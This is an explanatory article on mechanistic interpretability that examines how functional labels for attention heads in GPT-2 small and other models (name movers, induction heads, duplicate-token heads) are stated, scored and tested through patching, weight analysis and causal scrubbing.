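# Stating and Checking the Functional Labels of Neural-Network Circuits Without Expert Judgement

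## What a circuit claim says, and where expert judgement enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by tracing it to particular internal parts. In language models, the result is often a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that the researchers claim produces the behaviour.

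A published circuit usually comes with two claims. The localisation claim is that certain components, and not others, cause the behaviour. The functional label is a claim about what a component or circuit computes, usually shortened to a name such as "induction" or "name mover". Researchers test localisation by interfering with the components and measuring the change in the model's output, which a computer can do unaided. The label has mostly come from a person who looked at examples and chose a word. How much of the labelling a computer could also check depends on the evidence behind each claim.

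### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each component reads from that vector and adds its output back into it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

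h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components have added. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can work out how much of a logit came from one component.

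MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position, while attention heads move information between positions. Each head has two separable parts. The QK circuit compares the current position with itself and every earlier one and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The OV circuit determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. A head that puts weight 0.9 on "Mary" writes mostly what its OV circuit produces from "Mary". Calling a head a "name mover" therefore claims both that the QK circuit picks out the right name and that the OV circuit copies it.

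GPT-2 small, the model in the running example below, has 12 layers of 12 heads. L9H6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that this can push the model far outside its normal range and cause effects unrelated to the component's role. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name an attention head is passing on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

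Activation patching swaps in the component's output from one particular other input, and it takes three runs of the model. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so the answer flips to "John". The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With invented numbers:

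| Run | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +2.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | −2.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −3.0 |
| Clean, with head A's corrupted output | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −1.0 |

Patching head A moves the measure from 3.0 to −1.0, an effect of 4.0, which is two-thirds of the 6.0 difference between the two prompts. Patching head B instead would move it to 1.8, an effect of 1.2, or one-fifth of the difference. The arithmetic is simple in this toy example because nothing downstream reacts to the patch, but in real models later components often do.

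A patch detects only what differs between the two prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of swapping activations between "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is", which exposes the components that matter for Rome versus Paris but not those that make the answer a city. The measurement can also go wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists code that ablates the wrong quantity and accuracy scores that are already at their floor, so they cannot show further damage. It recommends held-out controls to distinguish a repeatable effect from arbitrary disruption.

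Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

### The IOI circuit and its 26 heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). They built prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. They took the swapped-in activations from prompts that used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated and none was the clear answer.

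They searched backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route and freezes the other heads at their original values, so that it measures direct influence. They first patched the route from each head straight to the logits. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. They then looked for heads that influence where the three helpful heads attend, found four, and traced what feeds those four in turn. At each stage they examined attention patterns, guessed at a function, and ran an experiment suited to the guess.

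The result was 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "John" stands for the repeated subject of the sentence (the S in "S-inhibition").

| Class | Heads | Evidence for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Average attention of 0.59 to the correct name; the more a head attends to a name, the more it writes towards it (correlation above 0.81); copy score above 95%, against under 20% for an average head |
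| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | The same pattern with the sign reversed; negative copy score of 98%, against 12% for an average head |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Average attention of 0.51 from the last token to the second "John"; patching them sends the name movers' attention back towards the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first; L0H1 and L3H0 also find repeats in random tokens |
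| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first; L5H5 and L6H9 also show induction on repeated random tokens |
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Influence the induction heads; attend mainly to the preceding token, in random text too |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute to the answer once the name movers are gone |

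The copy score measures whether a name passed directly through a head's OV circuit has one of the five highest logits.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is uneven. The name movers passed several separate tests. They assigned L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 to classes as "fuzzy" members, based on attention patterns that only roughly fit; L5H8 gives the relevant token a weight below 0.1. They did not have time for the weight-level checks that would have tested the duplicate token and induction labels more fully.

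The team was surprised to find backup name movers. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They "arbitrarily" kept the eight of these heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class. This single label covers heads that behaved in four different ways before the knockout. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Of the others, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one favoured the second.

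The induction heads in the IOI circuit raise a different difficulty, because their label leaves out what they do there. An induction head, after seeing A B … A, attends to B and raises its probability, but the IOI circuit doesn't need that prediction. When the researchers altered only the position information coming from the duplicate token and induction heads, they did at least 88% as much damage as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions did under 8%. In this circuit, the heads supply a pointer to where "John" first appeared. Two of them pass the random-token test for induction heads, so the label is accurate for those two but incomplete.

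### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues judged the finished circuit by three criteria. Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's, with every attention head outside the circuit mean-ablated. (The MLP layers keep running throughout. Knocking out all of them after the first makes the model fail the task.)

Faithfulness compares the two directly. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

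The completeness test is meant to catch redundancy. If a model has two parallel mechanisms and either suffices, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. The test therefore removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model. The gap between them, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for sets with a large gap found some as high as 3.09, nearly the entire original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret them.

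Minimality requires that every head matter in some setting. For each head, the researchers picked a suitable set of other heads to remove alongside it, and the head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

For comparison, the team tried a naive circuit with half as many heads as the full 26-head circuit. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. It did worse on completeness under random and class-wise knockouts, and both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. Faithfulness scores are fragile in other ways too, but even the original scores were not enough to identify the 26-head circuit as the better one.

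These criteria do not use the names given to the heads. Swapping "name mover" and "S-inhibition" throughout the write-up would leave every score unchanged, because the calculations take only a list of heads as input. These scores are evidence for the localisation claim.

One further experiment does bear on the labels. If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small rank the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a control sentence about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

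### Three labels for one circuit

People describe this circuit in at least three ways that are easy to confuse. "Name completion" labels the behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs. "Name mover" labels a component. The third description gives the algorithm, which is to find the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other one. Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right. For example, a model could complete names by a different procedure, or follow this procedure with heads that do much more than move names.

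The algorithm is also ambiguous. "Suppress the repeated name" could mean avoiding a token or avoiding a position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the S-inhibition heads with outputs from prompts where one signal was reversed or scrambled. The logit difference was approximately 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, where each signal counts +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the token signal counts 0 when scrambled. GPT-2 small therefore uses both signals and relies more on position. The three-step description fits either version, so anyone checking it must first settle which one it means.

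### A correct patch under a wrong label

Take head A from the patching example and suppose that it copies any capitalised word after the first word of the prompt, whether or not that word is a name. In the IOI prompts, the only such words are names. The S-inhibition heads steer head A away from "John", as they would any name mover, so it attends to "Mary" and writes "Mary". The patching effect is still 4.0, and that number is correct because the head does cause the answer.

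The label "name mover" is still wrong, and the other evidence would not reveal the error. The head attends to the correct name, and it writes more strongly towards a name the more it attends to it. It would also pass the copy-score test, because Wang and colleagues computed that score on names. Different inputs would distinguish it from a name mover. A strict name mover should copy "mary" and "john" in lower case but not "Toyota" and "Honda", while the invented head should do the reverse.

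Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that no available experiment can tell apart. The evidence identifies the class but not which hypothesis in it is correct. On IOI prompts, "copies names" and "copies capitalised words" belong to the same class. Joshi and colleagues also argue that ablating a circuit establishes the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

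What happened to the invented head has also happened to real ones. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, then gave the model questions about the colours of objects on a table. Most of the heads that had copied names, including L15H14 and L16H15, copied colour words in the new task. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were common to both. Merullo and colleagues call the copying heads "mover heads", which is the better label, although nothing in the name-task patching results had to change.

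Later work replaced the label of L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had called it a negative name mover because, on sentences about people giving each other things, it lowered the score of names it attended to. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues named this copy suppression and found that it accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect across that text.

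More targeted interventions can split some of these classes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests whether certain heads carry a name or only react to repetition. It replaces only what the head reads at the name's first mention with the value for a different name. If the head's contribution changes to match the substitute, the head is copying the name. However, *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that patching within a prompt, even when it follows best practice, does not establish that a head plays the same role across prompts.

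### Where people decide, and what a formal check could take over

Someone has to choose the vocabulary of labels, the definition of each label, the inputs to test it on, and the passing score, and then decide how to interpret the result. A formal check helps with some of these decisions much more than others.

Expert judgement can entirely determine how a result is interpreted. Path patching placed the "fuzzy" heads in the IOI circuit, but people chose their labels by looking at their attention patterns and judging them close enough to fit. If the rule for a label is fixed in advance, a program can decide whether L5H8 is an induction head.

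The pass mark is harder to set. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined L2H6, a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head. On 150 samples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. We can't calculate whether that is enough to justify the label, and Barez and colleagues admit that the thresholds in their own evaluation framework may lack theoretical grounding. Controls help somewhat, but somebody still has to decide how large the margin over them should be. A copy score of 95% means more when the average head scores 20%, and Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any circuit with random sets of components of the same size.

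The choice of test inputs alone can change a verdict. L0H10 fails the duplicate-token test on random tokens, but on web text it attends to the earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. Working from the weights reduces this dependence on the sample. McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 small's whole vocabulary through L10H7's OV circuit and found that for 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. This calculation requires no choice of prompts, but it assumes an idealised head attending to a single token that carries no information about its neighbours. A proof covering every input in some domain would go further, though a person would still have to choose the domain.

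A formal check still depends on a choice of definition, but it makes that choice explicit. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) re-examined the IOI classes using numerical scores. L0H5 replaced L0H10 as a duplicate token head, and only L5H5 and L6H9 of the four original induction heads kept their label, although the model's weights were the same as in 2022. Once both definitions are written down, the dispute is about which one is more useful, and two laboratories applying the same definition should get the same list.

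Formal checks help least with choosing the vocabulary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes naming components as the less formulaic part of circuit work, in which researchers rely on intuition and papers seldom report the hypotheses they dropped. A test can rank the labels that someone has proposed but cannot supply new ones, and Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts with no natural human description. Haklay and colleagues compare heads without using labels. They swap the QK and OV circuits of pairs of heads and treat the resulting change in the model's predictions as the distance between the two heads. They can then use these distances to score a proposed grouping of heads without consulting an expert's descriptions. L10H0 is close to the other name movers by this measure, but the group's name still has to come from elsewhere.

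## Writing a label as a measurable definition

"Induction head" started as a loose name. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2021 for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together in small transformers. The same group then wanted to count such heads in 34 models, which takes a rule that a program can apply. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties, which they measure while the model reads a random sequence of tokens twice:

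- Prefix matching: at a token A, the head attends to the token that came right after the earlier A.
- Copying: the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The test uses random tokens to rule out heads that attend to the right token without using the earlier copy of the sequence. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head might attend to "sat" because verbs often follow "cat", regardless of what followed "cat" the first time. In a random sequence, the patterns of English don't favour one next token over another, so a head that attends to the right one must be using the earlier copy. The drawback is that models rarely process such text, and a head may behave differently on ordinary sentences.

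### From an attention matrix to a score

Suppose the random sequence is "cup red seven", repeated once. Each row of the table shows how one invented head divides its attention when the model reaches the token on the left. Bold marks the cells that induction predicts.

| From | cup (1st) | red (1st) | seven (1st) | cup (2nd) | red (2nd) | seven (2nd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup (1st) | 1.00 | | | | | |
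| red (1st) | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | |
| seven (1st) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | |
| cup (2nd) | 0.15 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.10 | | |
| red (2nd) | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
| seven (2nd) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The prefix-matching score is the average of the bold cells, (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.60. This head is an induction head with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.7.

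A score of 0.60 is more impressive on a longer sequence. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.21 on these six tokens, but under 0.01 on 100 random tokens read twice. Real tests therefore use longer sequences. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) averages the score over 1,000 sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once.

The same matrix yields scores for two other labels. A previous-token head should put its weight just left of the diagonal, where this head averages 0.23. Most of that average comes from the 0.90 in the second row, where there is almost nothing else to attend to. A duplicate-token head should attend from each repeated token to its first appearance, where this head averages 0.08.

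None of these scores measures copying, because an attention matrix shows which positions a head attends to but not what the head adds to the residual stream. If this head lowered the logit of "red" whenever it attended to "red", its prefix-matching score would still be 0.60. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score has the same limitation because it uses only attention weights.

### Testing the weights instead

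The 2021 work also included a test that needs no text. Multiplying a head's OV circuit by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices gives a square table that shows, for every token the head might read, the change in every token's logit. An eigenvector of that table is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to the same mixture multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that reading the mixture makes the model more likely to output it, which is a kind of copying. Olsson and colleagues summarise a head by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative.

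Three invented heads with a vocabulary of two words show what the number captures:

| Head | Logit changes on reading "red" | Logit changes on reading "cup" | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | red +2, cup +1 | red +1, cup +2 | 3 and 1 | 1 |
| Swapper | red 0, cup +2 | red +2, cup 0 | 2 and −2 | 0 |
| Lopsided | red +1, cup 0 | red +3, cup +1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The score separates the copier from the swapper. But the lopsided head also gets a perfect score, even though reading "cup" raises "red" three times as much as it raises "cup". A high score on the eigenvalue test is therefore good evidence of copying, but not a definition of it.

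Prefix matching has a weight-based test too, and it relies on a particular mechanism. An attention head compares what is stored at two positions. On its own it can't tell that the token before B was A, because B's position starts out holding only B. In the small models that the group took apart, two heads solved this together:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies A's identity into the position of B.
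2. When A appears again, the induction head looks for positions that carry the note "A came before me" and finds B.
3. Its OV circuit copies B to the output.

The test traces that path through the weights. It scores every earlier head on how consistently that head attends to the previous token, scales the heads' matrices by those scores, combines them with the later head's QK circuit, and sums the eigenvalues of the result. A large positive sum means the later head attends more to positions whose preceding token matches the current one.

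### When behaviour, attention and mechanism disagree

In small models without MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues found that the weight-based measures agreed well with the scores from random tokens. They still defined induction by behaviour, because the weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs. This choice determines whether a head gets the label when it fits one definition but not another.

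One such head is in layer 7 of a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. On text that repeats the same content in English, French and German, it attends to the word that should come next in the translation. It scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, while a head that copies literally scores 0.75 and 0.89. Olsson and colleagues count the translation head as an induction head. A cutoff of 0.5 on both scores would exclude it, and a definition based on prefix matching alone would rank it above the literal copier.

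The opposite problem arises in GPT-2, where Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second route to the same behaviour. An earlier head attends from the second A back to the first and copies its position, for example 12. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 13. The induction head would pass the random-token test, but the weight test described above would not detect it because no previous-token head is involved.

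Requiring two heads would also be too strict. In one experiment, the team changed the architecture so that each position's key, the part that the QK circuit matches against, could mix in the key of the previous token. This made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which normally can't do induction, then became much better at using earlier context, presumably because single heads were now doing induction on their own.

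The behavioural definition is the most useful of the three for predicting a model's output. To tell whether two models work the same way inside, one needs to know the mechanism and shouldn't infer it from a behavioural score.

### Defining "name mover"

The name mover label has no agreed test like the one for induction. The nearest thing is the copy score of Wang and colleagues, which counts how often a name passed through the OV circuit reaches the top five logits. Suppose four names come out in these places:

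| Name fed in | Place among all logits | In the top five? |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1st | yes |
| Anna | 2nd | yes |
| John | 4th | yes |
| Peter | 9th | no |

The copy score is 75%. It would still be 75% if the head's output were a hundred times weaker, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change their order. A head with almost no influence on the model can therefore score 100%.

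The score also leaves out the QK circuit and assumes the head already attends to the name, so a head that never attends to names could pass. Many induction heads could also pass, since Olsson and colleagues describe them as one subset of the many heads that copy. The score covers only names, so the invented head that copies any capitalised word would pass too.

The IOI study did examine attention and influence in separate experiments, but it never combined them into a rule with cutoffs. Such a rule might require all of the following on a fixed set of prompts (the numbers are invented):

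- average attention of at least 0.5 to the name that the sentence does not repeat;
- a copy score of at least 90% on names;
- a copy score of at most 30% on common nouns;
- a drop of at least 10% in the logit difference when the head is ablated.

The third condition is the contentious one. It would probably exclude the heads in GPT-2 medium that Merullo and colleagues found copying colour words. Without it, those heads would qualify, but "name mover" would then mean a head that moves names among other things. The 2022 paper leaves open which meaning was intended.

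### Scoring every head in GPT-2 small

With a definition written down, a program can score all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, including those that nobody had reason to examine. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* does this on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. These are the ten highest induction scores:

| Head | Induction score | Label in the IOI circuit | Label after rescoring |
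|---|---|---|---|
| L5H1 | 0.936 | none | induction |
| L5H5 | 0.927 | induction | induction |
| L6H9 | 0.925 | induction | induction |
| L7H10 | 0.914 | none | induction |
| L7H2 | 0.849 | none | induction |
| L10H1 | 0.474 | backup name mover | backup name mover |
| L9H9 | 0.458 | name mover | name mover |
| L9H6 | 0.437 | name mover | name mover |
| L5H0 | 0.425 | none | induction |
| L10H7 | 0.367 | negative name mover | negative name mover |

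L5H8 and L5H9 lost the label because they are not in the top ten. L0H10 lost its duplicate-token label. These three heads are the "fuzzy" members of the IOI circuit, so the automatic test rejected the same heads that the original experts had doubted.

The four new induction heads don't show that the IOI study overlooked anything either, because Wang and colleagues were looking for heads that help complete one kind of sentence. A head can do induction on random tokens and contribute little to that task, so a general induction score isn't enough to decide which heads belong in the circuit.

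The last column also depends on whether a head already had a label, because the study called a top-ten head an induction head only if it had no other label. L5H0 therefore became an induction head at 0.425, while three heads with higher scores kept their existing labels. Any cutoff between 0.48 and 0.84 would have produced a cleaner list of five. Scoring attention alone also doesn't measure how a head affects the output. L10H7 is in the top ten for induction, but it is best known for lowering the logits of the tokens it attends to.

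Other rules count different numbers of heads in the same model. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads, or about three in GPT-2 small. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) also uses random repeated sequences and counts 16. The large gap in the table between 0.849 and 0.474 at least suggests where a natural boundary might lie.

For previous-token heads, the largest gap in scores comes after the first head. L4H11 scores 0.988 and the next head 0.533, and scores then fall gradually to 0.330 for the tenth. A cutoff at the gap would include only L4H11 and exclude L2H2, which the IOI study counted as a previous-token head. The projection-kernel study gave all ten heads the label, although it describes about a third of the tenth head's attention. The Pythia head that fitted its label on 42% of texts was a similar borderline case.

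### Duplicate-token heads under a new name

Balogh mainly studies a group of heads in GPT-2 small that seem to detect whether a token has appeared before. He compares them to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never gives false negatives, but it sometimes gives false positives, and these become more frequent as the set grows.

One test used 100 sentences that repeat a word, such as "doctor", each matched with one version that repeats nothing and another that uses a synonym, such as "physician". Four heads (L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0) gave repeated words at least 51 times as much attention as the baseline. The fifth-highest ratio was 2.7, so any threshold between 2.7 and 51 would have selected the same four heads.

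They are largely the duplicate-token heads again. L0H5, L0H1 and L1H11 rank first, second and fourth on Balogh's own duplicate-token score, and he accepts that the heads were already known. What he claims as new is the description, including the prediction that false alarms follow the Bloom filter formula:

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Here n is the number of different tokens seen so far, m is the filter's size in bits, and k is the number of separate checks it makes on each item. L1H11 fits this formula almost perfectly when m is about 5. Its false-alarm rate is 62.7% after five different tokens, 97.3% after 20 and 100% from 50 on. But the fit has two adjustable parameters and only five data points, three of which are at 100%. L0H1 and L0H5 don't follow the formula at all, since their false-alarm rates never exceed 4%, even after 180 different tokens. They raise fewer false alarms than a Bloom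 filter of their size could, so "Bloom filter" is a poor name for two of the three heads.

Balogh removed the duplicate-token label from the fourth head, L3H0, after a control experiment. He fixed the sequence length at 200 tokens, varied the number of distinct tokens, and counted a false alarm when a new token put more than 0.1 of its attention on earlier text. L3H0 gave a false alarm every time, even with only five distinct tokens in the context. He reclassified it as a head that attends to earlier text in general. He ranks it 50th as a duplicate-token head, whereas it ranks second by projection-kernel score, at 0.660.

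A likely reason for the clash is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head that finds no match must still attend to something. The projection-kernel study also measured how much attention each head gives to its own position: 0.918 for L0H1, 0.900 for L1H11 and 0.639 for L0H5, but only 0.163 for L3H0. The first three heads, which passed Balogh's control, tend to default to the current token, which doesn't count as a false alarm. L3H0 apparently defaults to earlier tokens, which does. The induction heads L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 also scored 100% on this control, but that doesn't show that they can't recognise a repeated token. The control may have separated the heads by where they attend when they find no match.

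The measurement also depends on the input text. In Balogh's sentences, L0H1 gives 0.478 of its attention to a repeated token's first appearance, and L3H0 gives 0.277. On random tokens, L0H1 gives 0.133 and L3H0 gives 0.660. Each head looks like the better duplicate-token head on one kind of input, so a definition that doesn't specify the input doesn't determine which head ranks higher.

A head that passes the test for its label on every input may still do other things. When Balogh mean-ablated the four candidate heads, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. If the heads only detected repetition, ablating them should have raised perplexity more on the sentences with a repeated word.

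### A baseline for "more than expected"

Uniform attention is a weak baseline for an attention score because trained heads tend to favour certain kinds of token wherever they occur. One head might favour names, for example, and another full stops. A better baseline would be the average attention a head gives to the same tokens.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how far a head's output deviates from a prediction based on its average attention. For each head, the authors average the attention from each kind of token to each other kind over a large body of text. Suppose the average attention from "was" is 0.3 to "October" and 0.1 to "cold" when they are present. In a context containing only those two, the predicted weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which are the same averages rescaled to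 sum to one. The predicted output combines these weights with what the head usually outputs for each token. The deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual outputs, so it is 0 when they point the same way.

Induction depends on word order, which the prediction ignores, so a head doing induction should deviate from the prediction. Adler and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 128 tokens of real text followed by a copy of the same text, and the average deviation jumped at the start of the copy. It rose most for L5H1, the head with the highest score in the table of induction heads. They also tracked the 144 heads of Pythia-160M through training. Deviation and induction score were uncorrelated early on. Their correlation rose to 0.71 around the point where induction heads form, then declined somewhat as other context-dependent heads developed.

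That decline shows why deviation can't define induction. It picks up any computation that depends on the particular context. The 20 GPT-2 heads that deviate most on ordinary text include the induction heads L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, but also five name movers or backup name movers and five heads that move information about absolute position. Previous-token heads tend to rank low because the ranking first averages each head's output over many contexts, which cancels out their departures from the prediction.

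A head's average behavior could serve as a null model for setting thresholds. One could compute the prefix-matching score that this average behavior predicts and require the real score to exceed it by a set margin. Adler and colleagues don't take this step. Their averages cover only the 1,000 most common tokens, so the random sequences would have to use only those tokens.

### When the label claims more than its test

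Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads narrowly to argue for a much broader hypothesis, that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, and they measured it by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th.

The evidence is strong in small models without MLPs, where removing the induction heads eliminates almost all of the improvement between the two positions. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads appear during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. But the team ran no ablations on its largest models and rates its evidence there as only correlational.

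"In-context learning" has another common meaning, which is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot:cold, tall:short, big:", a model should answer "small". Copying can't produce that answer, because "small" isn't in the prompt. Other researchers had traced this ability to function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Yin and Steinhardt score these heads by intervention:

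1. Average a head's output over many correct prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer reveal the task.
3. Insert the averaged output into the model as it reads a shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

If "small" rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the head scores 0.25 on that prompt. Unlike the induction score, this score measures what the head causes.

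Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. In GPT-2 small, each group has only about three heads, so the lack of overlap there means little. The scores are still related, since a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high on the function-vector score.

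That correlation probably confounded earlier ablation studies. Removing the top induction heads hurts performance on few-example tasks, but when Yin and Steinhardt spared any that were also top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, by contrast, losing induction heads did more damage than losing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

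Both groups could therefore be right about what they measured. The induction label had passed a test of copying random tokens, and ablations in small models had linked the heads to better prediction late in a text. Neither experiment tested learning a task from examples, but the phrase "in-context learning" made it easy to assume that they had.

A label that fits a head early in training may not fit it later. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They suggest that induction may help some heads develop into function-vector heads, which then stop doing it. Alternatively, those heads may still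 do induction along with other functions, which would lower their induction scores. They consider the second explanation less consistent with their ablations, because removing function-vector heads with little sign of induction was enough to hurt performance.

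## Testing what a label predicts under intervention

A prefix-matching score describes one head on its own. The usual account of induction also covers where an induction head gets its information, including the record of the preceding token that a previous-token head writes at B. If this account is right, a researcher could replace most of the other information reaching the induction head with information from unrelated text, and the model would predict just as well. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, turns this idea into a general procedure.

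### Which swaps a hypothesis permits

A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the model's actual computation, a graph of the proposed explanation, and a mapping from each node of the explanation to a part of the model. Each explanation node computes a specific value, such as whether a number is greater than 3. If a node has the same value on two inputs, the activations of the part it maps to should be interchangeable between those inputs. Activations that the explanation leaves out can come from any input.

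The team's toy example is a model that reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Components A, B and C feed into D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D combines the two answers, and C doesn't matter. When the model reads (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows A's activation to be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It doesn't allow the same replacement for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.

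The algorithm works back from the output and makes as many swaps as it can at once. With invented inputs, one run for (5, 6, 7) might go like this:

1. For D, pick a random input with the same final answer, say (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, pick one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, say (4, 1, 1).
3. For B, pick one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on the second number, say (9, 2, 5).
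4. For C, pick anything, say (2, 2, 9).
5. Run D on those three activations and score the output against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The same rule applies inside A, which gets its second and third numbers from another random input. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such runs. If the hypothesis is right, it should be as low as the original model's loss.

Changing a label changes the test. If A's label were "checks whether the first number is even", 5 and 8 would no longer be interchangeable, but 8 and 2 would be. The faithfulness score of the IOI circuit, by contrast, did not depend on the labels given to its heads. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues make the same distinction in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier write-up of the method. They consider ordinary ablations suited to claims about which components matter, but not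 about what information each one processes.

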